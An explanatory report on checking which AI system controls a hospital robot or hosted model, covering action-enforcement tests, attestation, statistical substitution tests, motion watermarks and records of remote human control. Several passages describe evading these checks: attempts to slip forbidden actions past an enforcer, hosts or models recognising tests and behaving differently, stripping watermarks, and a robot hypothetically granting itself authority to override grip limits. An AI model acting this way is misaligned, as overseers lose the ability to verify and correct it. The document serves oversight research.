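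The same distinction applies to what a robot remembers. In the researchers' example, a robot can harmlessly learn that a glass shelf flexes, so it should grip lower. But if it turned this lesson into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would be giving itself new authority.

The team tested the enforcement in software with 32 attempts to get forbidden actions past it. A version that checked actions by name let through 24 (75%). Two versions that examined the text of the action and its file paths let through 16 and 8. The last version traced what each action touched while it ran, and let none through. But the 32 attempts included a type that had defeated the simpler versions before the team built this one, so the result does not show how it would handle methods its designers had never seen. The tracing program is also separate from the robot software in which the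 team implemented the rest of the scheme. The team discloses that it built both, and says it knows of no demonstration that takes one robot through its whole working life under such a contract.

The zero depends on judging every action's effects correctly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no method can do this for all possible programs, which follows from Rice's theorem in mathematical logic, so they restrict the robot to a limited set of action types. That seems workable for opening files or spending money. Physical actions look harder, because the same arm movement can hand over a box or hit a patient, depending on who is standing there.

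Other weaknesses concern the people who sign. If the hospital's manager receives thirty requests a day to widen the limits, she will soon approve them without reading them. A contract that is too loose from the start also gives no protection. The researchers raise both problems and suggest lighter approval for routine changes.

A larger difficulty for a verifier is that the contract's hash does not reveal which AI model is running. A change of supplier is supposed to require a signature, but if the hosting company quietly replaces the model, the contract and its hash stay the same. The team tried to detect such a swap with a set of 24 questions, but two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave identical answers to all of them.

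Attestation could fill part of this gap. The program that enforces the contract and the one that does the learning are both fixed, so a measured boot can cover them. Protected hardware could also hash the weights after each night's learning and add the result to the signed log. The verifier could then check whether the weights in use at noon were the ones the declared learning program had produced the night before, but not whether the robot had learned anything dangerous.

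### The chip maker and the casing

A verifier who accepts a quote is trusting whoever put the key in the chip. If the factory generated the keys on a separate computer and somebody copied them from it, that person could validly sign a report for software that no robot is running. Birkholz and colleagues therefore treat factory security as part of the security of the whole scheme. If the robot's maker also designs the protected hardware and installs the keys, the hospital depends on the maker for the robot, the chip and the reference values.

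The chip also has to withstand attacks by people who have physical access to it. Some specialised chips resist being opened or deprived of power, while in a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, the casing may be the only barrier. Birkholz and colleagues note that an owner may reasonably trust a device kept on the owner's premises more than one that other people hold. A hospital has more reason to trust a robot locked in its basement overnight than one that a contractor keeps in a van.

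Even if the chip works perfectly, a match identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. The declared release may have an unnoticed fault or receive bad data. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the security features of ROS 2 protect messages between a robot's programs but do not establish that the data in them reflect the robot's physical state. A dirty camera does not change any hash. Neither does switching from autonomous driving to remote control, if the declared software allows both.

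Many robots cannot produce a report. Some processors don't need a separate chip to do so, and Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* describes a proof of concept in which software in a protected area performs the TPM's functions. Regulators can encourage such designs. According to Pillai and colleagues, India's aviation authority required protected hardware for its higher grade of drone certificate but not for a lower one. If a robot has no such hardware, a technician may be able to connect to it directly and copy its software. If the AI model runs on somebody else's server, that would not help, and the hospital would have to judge the model by its outputs.

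## Testing which AI model is running

An attestation report from the company that hosts the hospital's AI model would be stronger evidence than any test of behaviour, and producing one need not slow the model much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model inside protected hardware, and its throughput fell by less than 3% under heavy load. But the host has to agree to offer such reports, and some robots cannot produce them. Without a report, the hospital has to send the model requests and study its responses, and asking the model its name is not enough.

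### Comparing two sets of replies

Two copies of the same language model can give different replies to the same question, because a model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words. Comparing a system's replies word for word with those of a copy of the declared model therefore fails as a test. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and compared hosted services with their own copies on 100 questions, and the replies still never matched exactly. They blame small differences in how graphics processors calculate and in the software that different hosts use.

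A verifier therefore has to compare how often each kind of reply occurs:

1. Write down the declared model, its release and its settings.
2. Choose questions like those that people ask in ordinary use.
3. Collect replies from a trusted copy of the declared model under those settings.
4. Collect replies from the deployed system.
5. Calculate a score for the difference between the two sets.
6. Compare the score with the scores that arise when both sets come from the declared model.

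The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. If the verifier sets the threshold so that 5% of honest comparisons exceed it, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The detection rate is the share of substituted systems that exceed the same threshold. A pass means only that the test found no difference, and a weak test may miss a real one.

### Three ways to score the difference

Cai and colleagues used an existing equality test that counts the positions at which two replies have the same word. If the host runs the declared model, its replies should match those from a copy of that model about as often as the copy's replies match one another. When a fifth of the host's replies came from a compressed version of the same model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The team also trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed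 models from that of the originals, but they were right about half the time, no better than chance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a service against a copy of the model it claims to run. The tester sends 100 ordinary questions to the service once each and has the copy answer each question 100 times. The copy is then used to score every reply by how far down the copy's list of likely next words the reply's words rank. If the service runs the same model, its score for each question is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100 scores, so it should fall in the top tenth for about ten of the 100 questions. If it does so for thirty, the service differs from the copy in some way.

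In October the company TokenRhythm Technologies published a method that looks for single replies that do not fit. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each reply is to the declared model. The surprise of a word is −log p, where p is the probability that the declared model gives it. For a whole reply:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

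Suppose a reply has 25 words, and each word has an expected surprise of 1 under the model, with a standard deviation of 1. The total should then be about 25, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5. If the actual total is 43, z is (43 − 25)/5 = 3.6. The method counts the replies with z above 3.

Before counting odd replies, the method fits one temperature to the whole batch so that the z-scores centre on zero. The reasoning is that a legitimate change of settings shifts all the replies together, while a second model produces scattered replies that remain odd at any temperature. To set the threshold, the team generated replies from the declared model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a count that each would exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold was between five and eight odd replies in 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

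| Test | What the verifier needs | Calls to the service | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Cai and colleagues) | Replies from a trusted copy | Questions drawn from 25 texts | About 5% when a fifth of replies came from an 8-bit version | Set at 5% |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The declared model's weights | 100, one per question | 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions, averaged over all shares of substitution from none to total | Set at 5%; 6% to 9% for the same model on another graphics card |
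| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | The declared model's weights | 200, one per question | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a tenth of replies came from another model | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |

The detection rates can't be used to rank the tests because they are for different substitutes and different shares. Mei and colleagues ran the other two tests against a 10% substitution, and neither detected it. But they had adapted both tests and recalibrated them to tolerate every legitimate configuration, which the originals were not designed to do, and the company has an interest in the result. Their own experiments stop at a 25% share. If a host replaced the model completely, the whole batch would shift, and fitting the temperature might absorb part of that shift. Zhu and colleagues tested complete replacement, so a careful verifier might run both methods.

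The hospital can't get the weights if the declared model is commercial and its developer keeps them secret. For the equality test, it could instead buy reference replies directly from the developer. Some services also return the probability of each word. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can give, but a host can stop returning them.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that requires the host's cooperation. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words to favour slightly when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor can later count those words in the summaries to check which model wrote them, without access to the server. This verifies only the summary, since the host could use a different model to generate the answer.

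### Why an honest service can look different

A hosting company can save memory by compressing a model, for instance by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Compression to 8 bits has little effect. Cai and colleagues found that one large model scored 78.2% on a standard test of knowledge before compression and 77.8% after. Zhu and colleagues' rank test flagged the 8-bit versions of two models about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag the originals. An 8-bit copy arguably complies with the company's declaration if that gives only the model's name, but it does not comply if the declaration also includes a hash.

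A host's settings can affect test results more than compression does. Some hosts apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their calibration, the developer's own service failed 27% of the tests on its own model. Another host, which openly adds its own instructions to every conversation, failed 79% of the tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. Repeating the test would not clear that host, because the same instructions would make it fail again.

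A missing space can be enough to make the equality test flag a service. One service left out the space at the start of each reply, and the test flagged it every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

An update can also make an honest hosting company fail the test, for example if the company installs a new release on Tuesday, as agreed, and the hospital compares Wednesday's replies with a copy of the old one. The reference copy has to be the release that was due to run on the day of the test.

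The rank test flagged the same Llama model at two commercial hosts in 96% and 99% of trials, which shows that the replies differed from the reference but not why. After such a result, the hospital should first repeat the comparison under the host's actual settings. It should have those settings in writing before the test, because a host that discloses them only after an alarm can choose the settings that best explain the alarm.

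### When only some replies come from another model

A host that wants to save money doesn't have to replace the model everywhere. Suppose it sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper one. The chance that n replies include at least one from the cheaper model is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For n = 59 this is 95.2%, so the hospital can be fairly sure that 59 replies include at least one from the cheap model. But it would not know which reply that was, or that there was one, because a cheap model's answer to "Where is the lift?" may be word for word what the declared model would have said.

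If a substitute model answers 5% of queries, a sample of 200 replies will contain about ten from the substitute, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 20,000. Yet with this sample size and share, Mei and colleagues' detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the substitute and the length of the replies. In their short-reply test of the Qwen model, the alarm went off only if at least eight replies looked odd, so most of the ten had to stand out. The test detected a substitute from another developer 76% of the time, but detected the previous release of the same model only 9% of the time.

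Testing more replies usually improves detection. When that previous release wrote 10% of the replies, doubling the number tested to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%. But one version of it, served from the developer's own platform, was very hard to detect in long replies. Even when it wrote a quarter of them, testing 400 replies detected it only 7% of the time.

The odds formula can be used to calculate how much a test result should change the hospital's confidence in its host. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that the host is honest, and the only alternative is the previous release. In one of the long-reply tests, the detection rate was 69% at a 10% share and 19% at a 5% share, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. With these rates, a pass raises the hospital's confidence to 96.7% if the suspected share is 10%, but only to 91.7% if it is 5%. An alarm at the 10% share would lower it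 to 2.5%, assuming the host uses ordinary settings. If the host adds its own instructions, an alarm would be almost no evidence of dishonesty.

All of this assumes that the host picks at random which requests go to the cheaper model. If it uses that model only when its servers are busy, 59 replies collected at three in the morning may include none from the cheaper model. The hospital should spread its sample over the whole week.

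### Marks in a robot's movements

So far, these studies have tested only text services, not robots. The hospital could use such tests on the language model that answers visitors' questions, but not directly on the control policy, the AI model that turns sensor readings into movements. Movements also depend on the floor, the load and the wear on the wheels, so two robots with the same policy will move differently.

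A maker can get around this by putting a hidden mark, or watermark, in the movements. Many control policies add a little randomness to each action:

action = usual action + scale × noise

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a method called CoNoCo, which replaces the ordinary noise in a robot's actions with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a chosen band of frequencies. Any single action is as likely as before, but over time the robot's small deviations follow a pattern that only someone with the key can reproduce.

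To look for the mark, the verifier regenerates the pattern, matches it to the timing of the recording and calculates its coherency with the robot's measured speed. Coherency is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how steadily two signals keep in step at a given frequency. A heavy robot responds to its motors late and weakly, but if it always does so in the same way, the coherency stays the same. In ideal conditions:

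coherency² = r / (r + 1)

Here r is the strength of the mark divided by the strength of everything else in the recording at that frequency. If the two are equal, the coherency is about 0.71. If the mark is one-ninth as strong as the rest, the coherency is about 0.32.

The team tested this on a real wheeled robot, a RoboMaster, in 40 runs of 50 seconds each with the mark and 40 without. They could reliably detect the mark with the right key but not with a wrong one, and the marked robot drove much like the unmarked one. These measurements came from a motion-capture system, which uses several cameras to track a robot precisely. The near-perfect results from ordinary video were for simulated robots, filmed by a simulated camera with a clear view throughout. Detecting the mark in real footage from a hospital corridor would be harder, because people and trolleys would block the view. The method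 also works only with policies that use randomness, and not all do.

### Marks in the motor commands

In June, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the mark deeper inside the model. The newer robot models they study start from a list of random numbers, the seed, and turn it into a short sequence of movements that suits the camera picture and the instruction. The owner blends the seed with a second list, which a secret key generates:

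marked seed = √(1 − β²) × ordinary seed + β × keyed list

The strength β lies between 0 and 1. The formula keeps the average and spread of the numbers unchanged, so a marked seed looks like any other. In the main experiments β was 1, so the keyed list completely replaced the ordinary seed, but in at most five movement sequences per run.

The verifier records the commands that reach the motors and searches for the seed that would have made the owner's model produce them. It then checks whether that seed is more similar to the keyed list than to the lists from 32 wrong keys. This works even though the verifier sees only part of the model's output. In one case, the robot arm used 7 of the model's 32 output channels.

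The team tested two models on two sets of simulated tasks. With 16 runs, the verifier detected the mark every time in all four combinations of model and task set, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual false-alarm rate on unmarked runs reached 2.4% in one combination. The mark's effect on the share of tasks completed ranged from a drop of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7.

A maker could also give each customer a different key, to learn whose copy a robot is running. With 33 possible keys and 16 runs, the verifier always identified the right key. A single run was enough for one model, but for the other, the verifier identified the right key from a single run only 23% or 44% of the time, depending on the tasks.

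Liu and colleagues doubt that marks like CoNoCo's would survive an operator who wanted to remove them. They built a simple mark of that general kind and found that processing the motor commands cut the single-run detection rate from 82% to 17% for one model and from 95% to 18% for the other, while changing the movements only modestly. Amir and colleagues argue that removing CoNoCo's mark would damage the robot's performance, but that depends on how much the mark overlaps with movements the robot needs. Strong processing also cut the newer mark's detection rate below 20% in one combination, even with 64 runs, while the robot still completed most of its tasks.

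### What a mark shows, and robots without one

A detected mark shows where a policy came from, but not which release it is. Liu and colleagues could still detect their mark after training the marked models further on new tasks. So if the integrator had retrained the policy on the hospital's corridors, unit 17 could still carry the maker's mark but behave quite differently from the safety-tested release.

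A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detected one. When Liu and colleagues trained a new model to imitate a marked one, the verifier did no better than chance on the imitation. Both marks are in the random numbers, not the weights, so a genuine copy that runs with an ordinary random number generator has no mark. An integrator who smooths the motor commands for a gentler ride might hide the mark by accident. The maker may also never have marked that release.

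These methods are meant for makers who suspect theft, so the maker holds the key. If the hospital wants to know whether the maker supplied the right policy, it has to rely on the maker's own report that it found its mark. An outside laboratory could hold the key instead, but to use Liu and colleagues' method it would also need the maker's model and access to the motor commands.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark a model's weights by training the model on pictures that contain a hidden message. The mark has no effect in normal operation. To read it, the verifier replaces two parts of the model with the verifier's own versions, so the operator has to give access to those parts.

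If nobody has marked the policy, the verifier has only the robot's movements to go on. Sun and colleagues warn that different policies can behave very similarly when they succeed at the same task, so identifying a policy from its behaviour is unreliable. Identifying a model from its text answers is also unreliable if the questions are too easy, as were the 24 that Qin and colleagues tried.

A verifier could try to adapt the rank test by feeding unit 17's recorded camera pictures to a trusted copy of the declared planner, generating 100 routes for each moment and checking where the real route ranks among them. Difficult moments, such as when a bed blocks half the corridor, would probably reveal more than an empty corridor. This is only an idea, and it would need the planner's weights and the exact inputs. The text studies give no false-alarm rate for it.

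### Tests that the system recognises

A host could pass a test by recognising it, as Volkswagen's cars did. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming questions with well-known test sets and uses the declared model only for the matches. The host could also substitute a smaller share of replies when a customer starts to repeat questions. They present this as a threat and did not measure whether any host does it. An AI model might also respond differently on its own if a question seemed to be a test, and the hospital could not easily tell this from the host deliberately switching models.

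The equality test is the most vulnerable to this because it typically needs several replies to the same question. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary questions and asked each one only once so that their test would look like normal traffic. They say they have not tried it against a host that knows how the test works.

The hospital may be able to test the model without sending any new questions, because Mei and colleagues' method can score replies that already exist. The hospital could score the replies in 200 real exchanges from last month's records. The host could not have recognised those questions as a test, because nobody had planned one when they were sent. The calculation takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The hospital would need the full text of each exchange, including the instructions, and permission to use what patients said.

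An announced test would also be useful for comparison with questions sent in ordinary use. If 200 announced questions produce two odd replies and 200 similar questions from ordinary use produce fourteen, honest settings would not easily explain the difference, because the host's temperature, penalties and instructions should have been the same for both.

The equivalent test for movement is to record unit 17 on its normal rounds as well as on the maker's demonstration course, because a robot could recognise the course from its layout. The contract has to allow unannounced recording. The hospital should not stage obstacles near patients to make the rounds more informative, so it may have to wait several weeks until beds have blocked the corridor often enough in ordinary use.

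## Finding out who or what is directing the machine

A test of an AI model's behaviour is valid only if the model produced that behaviour. If a contractor's employee was steering unit 17 past the beds while the hospital recorded its rounds, the recording shows how that employee drives, and comparing it with the declared planner could raise a false alarm. The hospital needs to know who or what was controlling the robot during each minute of the recording.

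### From on-board software to a person with a joystick

Four arrangements are common, and they differ in what comes over the radio link.

| Arrangement | What decides the next movement | What the machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| On-board autonomy | Software in the machine | Perhaps only a destination |
| Remote AI model | A model on a server, usually with on-board software for braking | Routes or movements |
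| Remote assistance | The machine's software, after a person's advice or approval | An answer, an approval or a suggested path |
| Teleoperation | A person | A steady stream of movement commands |

One robot can go through all four kinds of control in ten minutes. Suppose unit 17 leaves the pharmacy at 14:00 on a route from the remote server. At 14:03 it enters a lobby with no signal, and its own software drives it slowly to the far door. At 14:05 a bed blocks the corridor, so the robot sends a picture to the contractor, where an employee approves a path to the left of the bed. At 14:07 a wheel catches on a door sill, and the employee backs the robot up a metre with a joystick before the software takes over again. The screen shows "autonomous" the whole time. No single answer covers who directed the robot that afternoon, but at 14:07 it was the contractor's employee.

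In January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and stopped almost immediately after the collision. The child reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. An investigator needs the software's records to examine the collision, and the agent's records as well to examine the move to the kerb.

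Companies' names for these arrangements are a poor guide to what remote staff can do. Motional, a robotaxi company, says it has no "Remote Assistance Operators" and instead uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance", in which staff approve the car's plans or suggest paths. According to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, the trucking company Bot Auto says its remote assistants never drive, but they can switch on a truck's hazard lights or help shut it down at a police officer's direction. A verifier should ask for the full list of commands the remote desk can send.

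Humanoid robots make the question harder because people readily assume that a machine with a face is acting by itself. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg later reported that the robots had walked under their own software while employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and gestures, so software and a person were probably controlling the same robot at once. A year later, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried 1X's household robot, NEO, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every chore she saw it do. 1X was open about this, but a viewer of the video could otherwise easily have credited the software.

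### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often these staff intervene. His office also published the companies' letters in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

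Several companies called the rate a trade secret. Waymo argues in its letter that disclosure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and May Mobility adds that the numbers would mislead without a standard way of counting. The second objection has some merit. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and one company might count those as interventions while another did not. But a regulator could publish a definition, and it could protect trade secrets by receiving the figures in confidence. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

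Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles. Without the total number of interactions, we can't tell whether the cars now need less help overall.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. It was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence rather than an American one, and Waymo says only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. The agents' location also determines who can demand evidence, so an American investigator may find it harder to interview an agent abroad or obtain a foreign contractor's work records.

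Tesla was the only company that described staff taking direct control. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control starts only from a standstill. Staff can also nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards without taking over. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

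The office also asked about latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker:

| Company | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 to American centres, 250 to those abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to worker, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo replies that an agent takes seconds to read and answer a request anyway, so another tenth of a second matters little while the software is still driving. That seems right for advice, but it does not apply to direct control, since a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. The research applies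 most clearly to Tesla, which gave no figure.

All seven said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it, and says it checks in every software release that cars reject unsafe suggestions. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, also audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. It spent several days at a site and assessed, among other things, whether the agents were assisting or driving. Such an audit is considerably better evidence than a letter, but Waymo's letter gives only its own summary of the result. The standard also came from an industry consortium in which Aurora, by its own account, led the work on defining remote assistance.

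On 31 March Markey (2026) asked NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. He acknowledged that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be a useful backup. His office announced a bill that would set rules on the location, latency and qualifications of remote staff and require companies to report on them.

California moved faster, announcing its new rules on 28 April 2026 in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules set licence and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, and companies must now report more about system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The article's list of reportable items does not include how often remote staff give advice, though a sudden rise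 in immobilised vehicles might be an indirect sign that help was slow to arrive.

A separate California bill became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Before it passed, the Office of Senator Dave Cortese described it as requiring remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*). Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and, according to the company, never drive. Whether such a rule applies to them depends on how the law defines a remote driver.

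### Switching off the radio links

A hospital doesn't have to wait for disclosures. It can cut the robot's links and see whether the robot still works:

1. Choose the task and the obstacles without telling the operator in advance.
2. Station someone beside the robot with a physical stop button, because cutting the links also disables any remote stop.
3. Disable Wi-Fi, mobile data, Bluetooth and the joystick receiver, or use a shielded room. (Jamming the signals is illegal in many countries.)
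4. Run a radio receiver throughout to detect any transmission that remains.
5. Repeat the task with the links on and compare speed, pauses and errors.

If unit 17 delivers its blood samples with every communication link off, it needed no outside controller for that task during that trial. On ordinary days, a contractor's employee might still steer it each morning because that is quicker. The robot may also have stored a route from the server before the trial.

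A short trial can easily miss a robot's occasional need for help. If the robot needs help on one trip in 50, it will complete ten trips in a row without help 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The hospital would need to observe 149 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the robot need help at least once. A verifier can improve the odds by staging difficult situations, such as a blocked door or an unfamiliar trolley, in an empty corridor.

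A robot's stopping when the links go down is even harder to interpret. The companies that wrote to Markey described vehicles that pull over or come to a safe stop as a precaution if they lose contact. A hospital robot that gets its routes from a remote AI model will also stop, though nobody was steering it. A stop therefore shows that the robot depends on the link in some way, but not whether a person is at the other end. The maker may be able to turn off the automatic stop for a trial in a closed building, which would rule out a precautionary stop as the explanation.

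Accidents sometimes reveal more than a planned trial. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) mentions that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that so many requests arrived at once that replies were late. A trial on a normal day with one car and no radio link would probably have missed this dependence, because the traffic lights would have been working.

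### Watching the network

Encryption hides the content of messages but usually not their size and timing. If the robot uses the hospital's Wi-Fi, the hospital can record both without the contractor's help.

Teleoperation normally needs live video from the robot and a steady stream of commands back, such as the 50 messages a second in Gonzales and colleagues' experiment. Remote assistance might involve only one burst of pictures when the robot gets stuck, followed by a short reply. The hospital can also compare the robot's network traffic with corridor footage. If incoming messages regularly arrive a fraction of a second before the robot turns, something outside the robot is probably choosing the turns.

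A machine's remote controller could be a person or a program. Both receive pictures from the machine and send back movement commands, so their network traffic can look similar. Heavy traffic may also be unrelated to control, for instance if the maker collects video to train its next model.

Light network traffic is easier to interpret. If unit 17 exchanged only a few kilobytes over the hospital's Wi-Fi in an hour of driving, nobody was steering it by live video over that network. But the robot may have its own mobile connection, which the hospital's Wi-Fi equipment would not detect, so a technician may have to open the casing to look for other radios.

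### Matching command logs with staffing records

To distinguish a person from a program, the hospital needs records from the remote desk. The command log should name the account behind each command, and the hospital can compare the log with records made for other purposes: shift rotas, door badges, workstation logins and invoices. If the log shows a takeover at 14:07 by an employee whose badge left the building at 13:30, somebody else was using that account or one of the clocks was wrong.

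Invoices are particularly useful because a contractor that wants to keep takeovers out of its log still wants payment for the hours its staff spent on them. If it bills the hospital for 60 hours of remote steering in a month and the log shows only four, it needs to explain the difference.

The seven companies describe logs that could support such a comparison. Aurora starts recording a session when a worker opens the remote assistance tool, and links the recording to that worker's identifier. Tesla's software assigns workers to cars, so they cannot connect to one at will. May Mobility logs every proposal from its remote staff in the vehicle's log and records their screens during shifts, but does not keep the raw data streamed to them after the session ends. An investigator might therefore know exactly what a worker proposed but not what the worker saw, unless the vehicle kept a copy of the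 data or the screen recording is clear enough. All these records belong to the company under examination, but they are harder to falsify consistently than a single statement because different systems and people produce them.

Staffing figures can also rule out some claims without any log. Waymo's 70 agents amount to 11,760 hours of work a week, and its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. That leaves at most 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile. A mile at 20 mph takes three minutes, so agents could have been attending to the cars for no more than about 6% of the driving time and can't be secretly driving the whole fleet. But 10.6 seconds is long enough for a brief answer every mile, so the calculation doesn't show how often they help. All the figures are Waymo's own, so payroll records for the agents would make the calculation much stronger.

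### Listing every account and key

A log covers only commands sent through the channels connected to it. The maker's support engineers may be able to move unit 17 through a maintenance tool that the contractor has never seen, and the integrator may still have a login from when it installed the robot. The hospital should therefore list every account, cryptographic key, joystick and tablet that can send the robot a command. For each, it should note who holds it, what it can make the robot do, when someone last used it and who can cancel it.

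The robot's own list of accepted keys is a better starting point than the contractor's list of employees, because a forgotten key will not appear on a staff list. The hospital can then cancel every key it can't explain and see who reports losing access. A shared login is a serious defect even when everyone who uses it is honest, because if six people share it, the log can show only that one of them sent a command.

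Some companies limit these powers fairly tightly. Waymo gives each agent's account only the functions that agent has passed a test for, and agents cannot change their own permissions. May Mobility requires certificates on both sides of the connection and blocks expired commands. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that regulators should know what a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs it and how quickly the company can withdraw that authority. A hospital can measure the speed of withdrawal by cancelling a test account at 10:00 and recording when unit 17 stops accepting commands from it. If the robot accepts them until its next restart, a dismissed employee might still be able to steer it that afternoon.

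The inventory establishes who could have sent a command. To find out who did, an investigator needs a record from the time.

### What a recorder has to store

Four items would settle most disputes about control:

- the mode, such as autonomous driving, waiting for advice or teleoperation
- the source of each command, down to the individual account or program
- the versions of the software and the AI model that were running
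- the time, from clocks that the robot and the remote desk keep synchronised

The fourth is easy to neglect. Suppose an employee sends a command at 14:07:10 and the robot moves half a second later, but its clock is two seconds slow. The robot logs the movement as happening at 14:07:08.5, before the command, so the software appears to have started it without human direction.

For remote assistance, the recorder should also store the question, the pictures sent with it, the answer, and whether the software accepted, changed or rejected the answer. It should store unanswered requests too, because the machine may have gone ahead alone. Apart from the pictures, the log takes up little space. Ten entries a second of 100 bytes each add up to about 86 megabytes a day, or 32 gigabytes a year. The robot should regularly send a hash of the log to someone other than the operator, so that nobody can rewrite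 the log later without detection.

Existing rules for vehicles cover only part of this. The American regulation on event data recorders specifies items such as speed, braking and seat-belt use in the seconds around a crash. California law requires autonomous vehicles to store the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Neither rule guarantees a record if a vehicle breaks the law without hitting anything. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to what a verifier needs because it requires a car to store the date, time and reason for every switch between the system and the driver. It also requires the software version to be identifiable. But the regulation is written for cars with a driver in the seat, so the records do not have to distinguish that person from a remote operator in another country.

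In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. To show who was in control, it would also have to store remote commands. A robot that helps people wash and dress would be recording them, which is a privacy problem that aircraft mostly avoid. A log of commands without pictures would avoid much of that problem and still be enough to settle most questions about control.

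### The Waymo that passed a school bus

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how these records fit together. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

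This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, three of them before the Waymo sent its question.

The NTSB bases its account of the car's movements on video. The bus had several outside cameras, including some that film vehicles that fail to stop, and their footage is independent of Waymo because the school district owns the bus. But these cameras could not have recorded the question or the answer. The NTSB does not say how it obtained them. They presumably came from Waymo, which, like the school district, is a party to the investigation.

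Without that exchange, investigators could easily have blamed the wrong cause, because either bad advice or a software fault could explain the video from 12 January. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus would in certain circumstances set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

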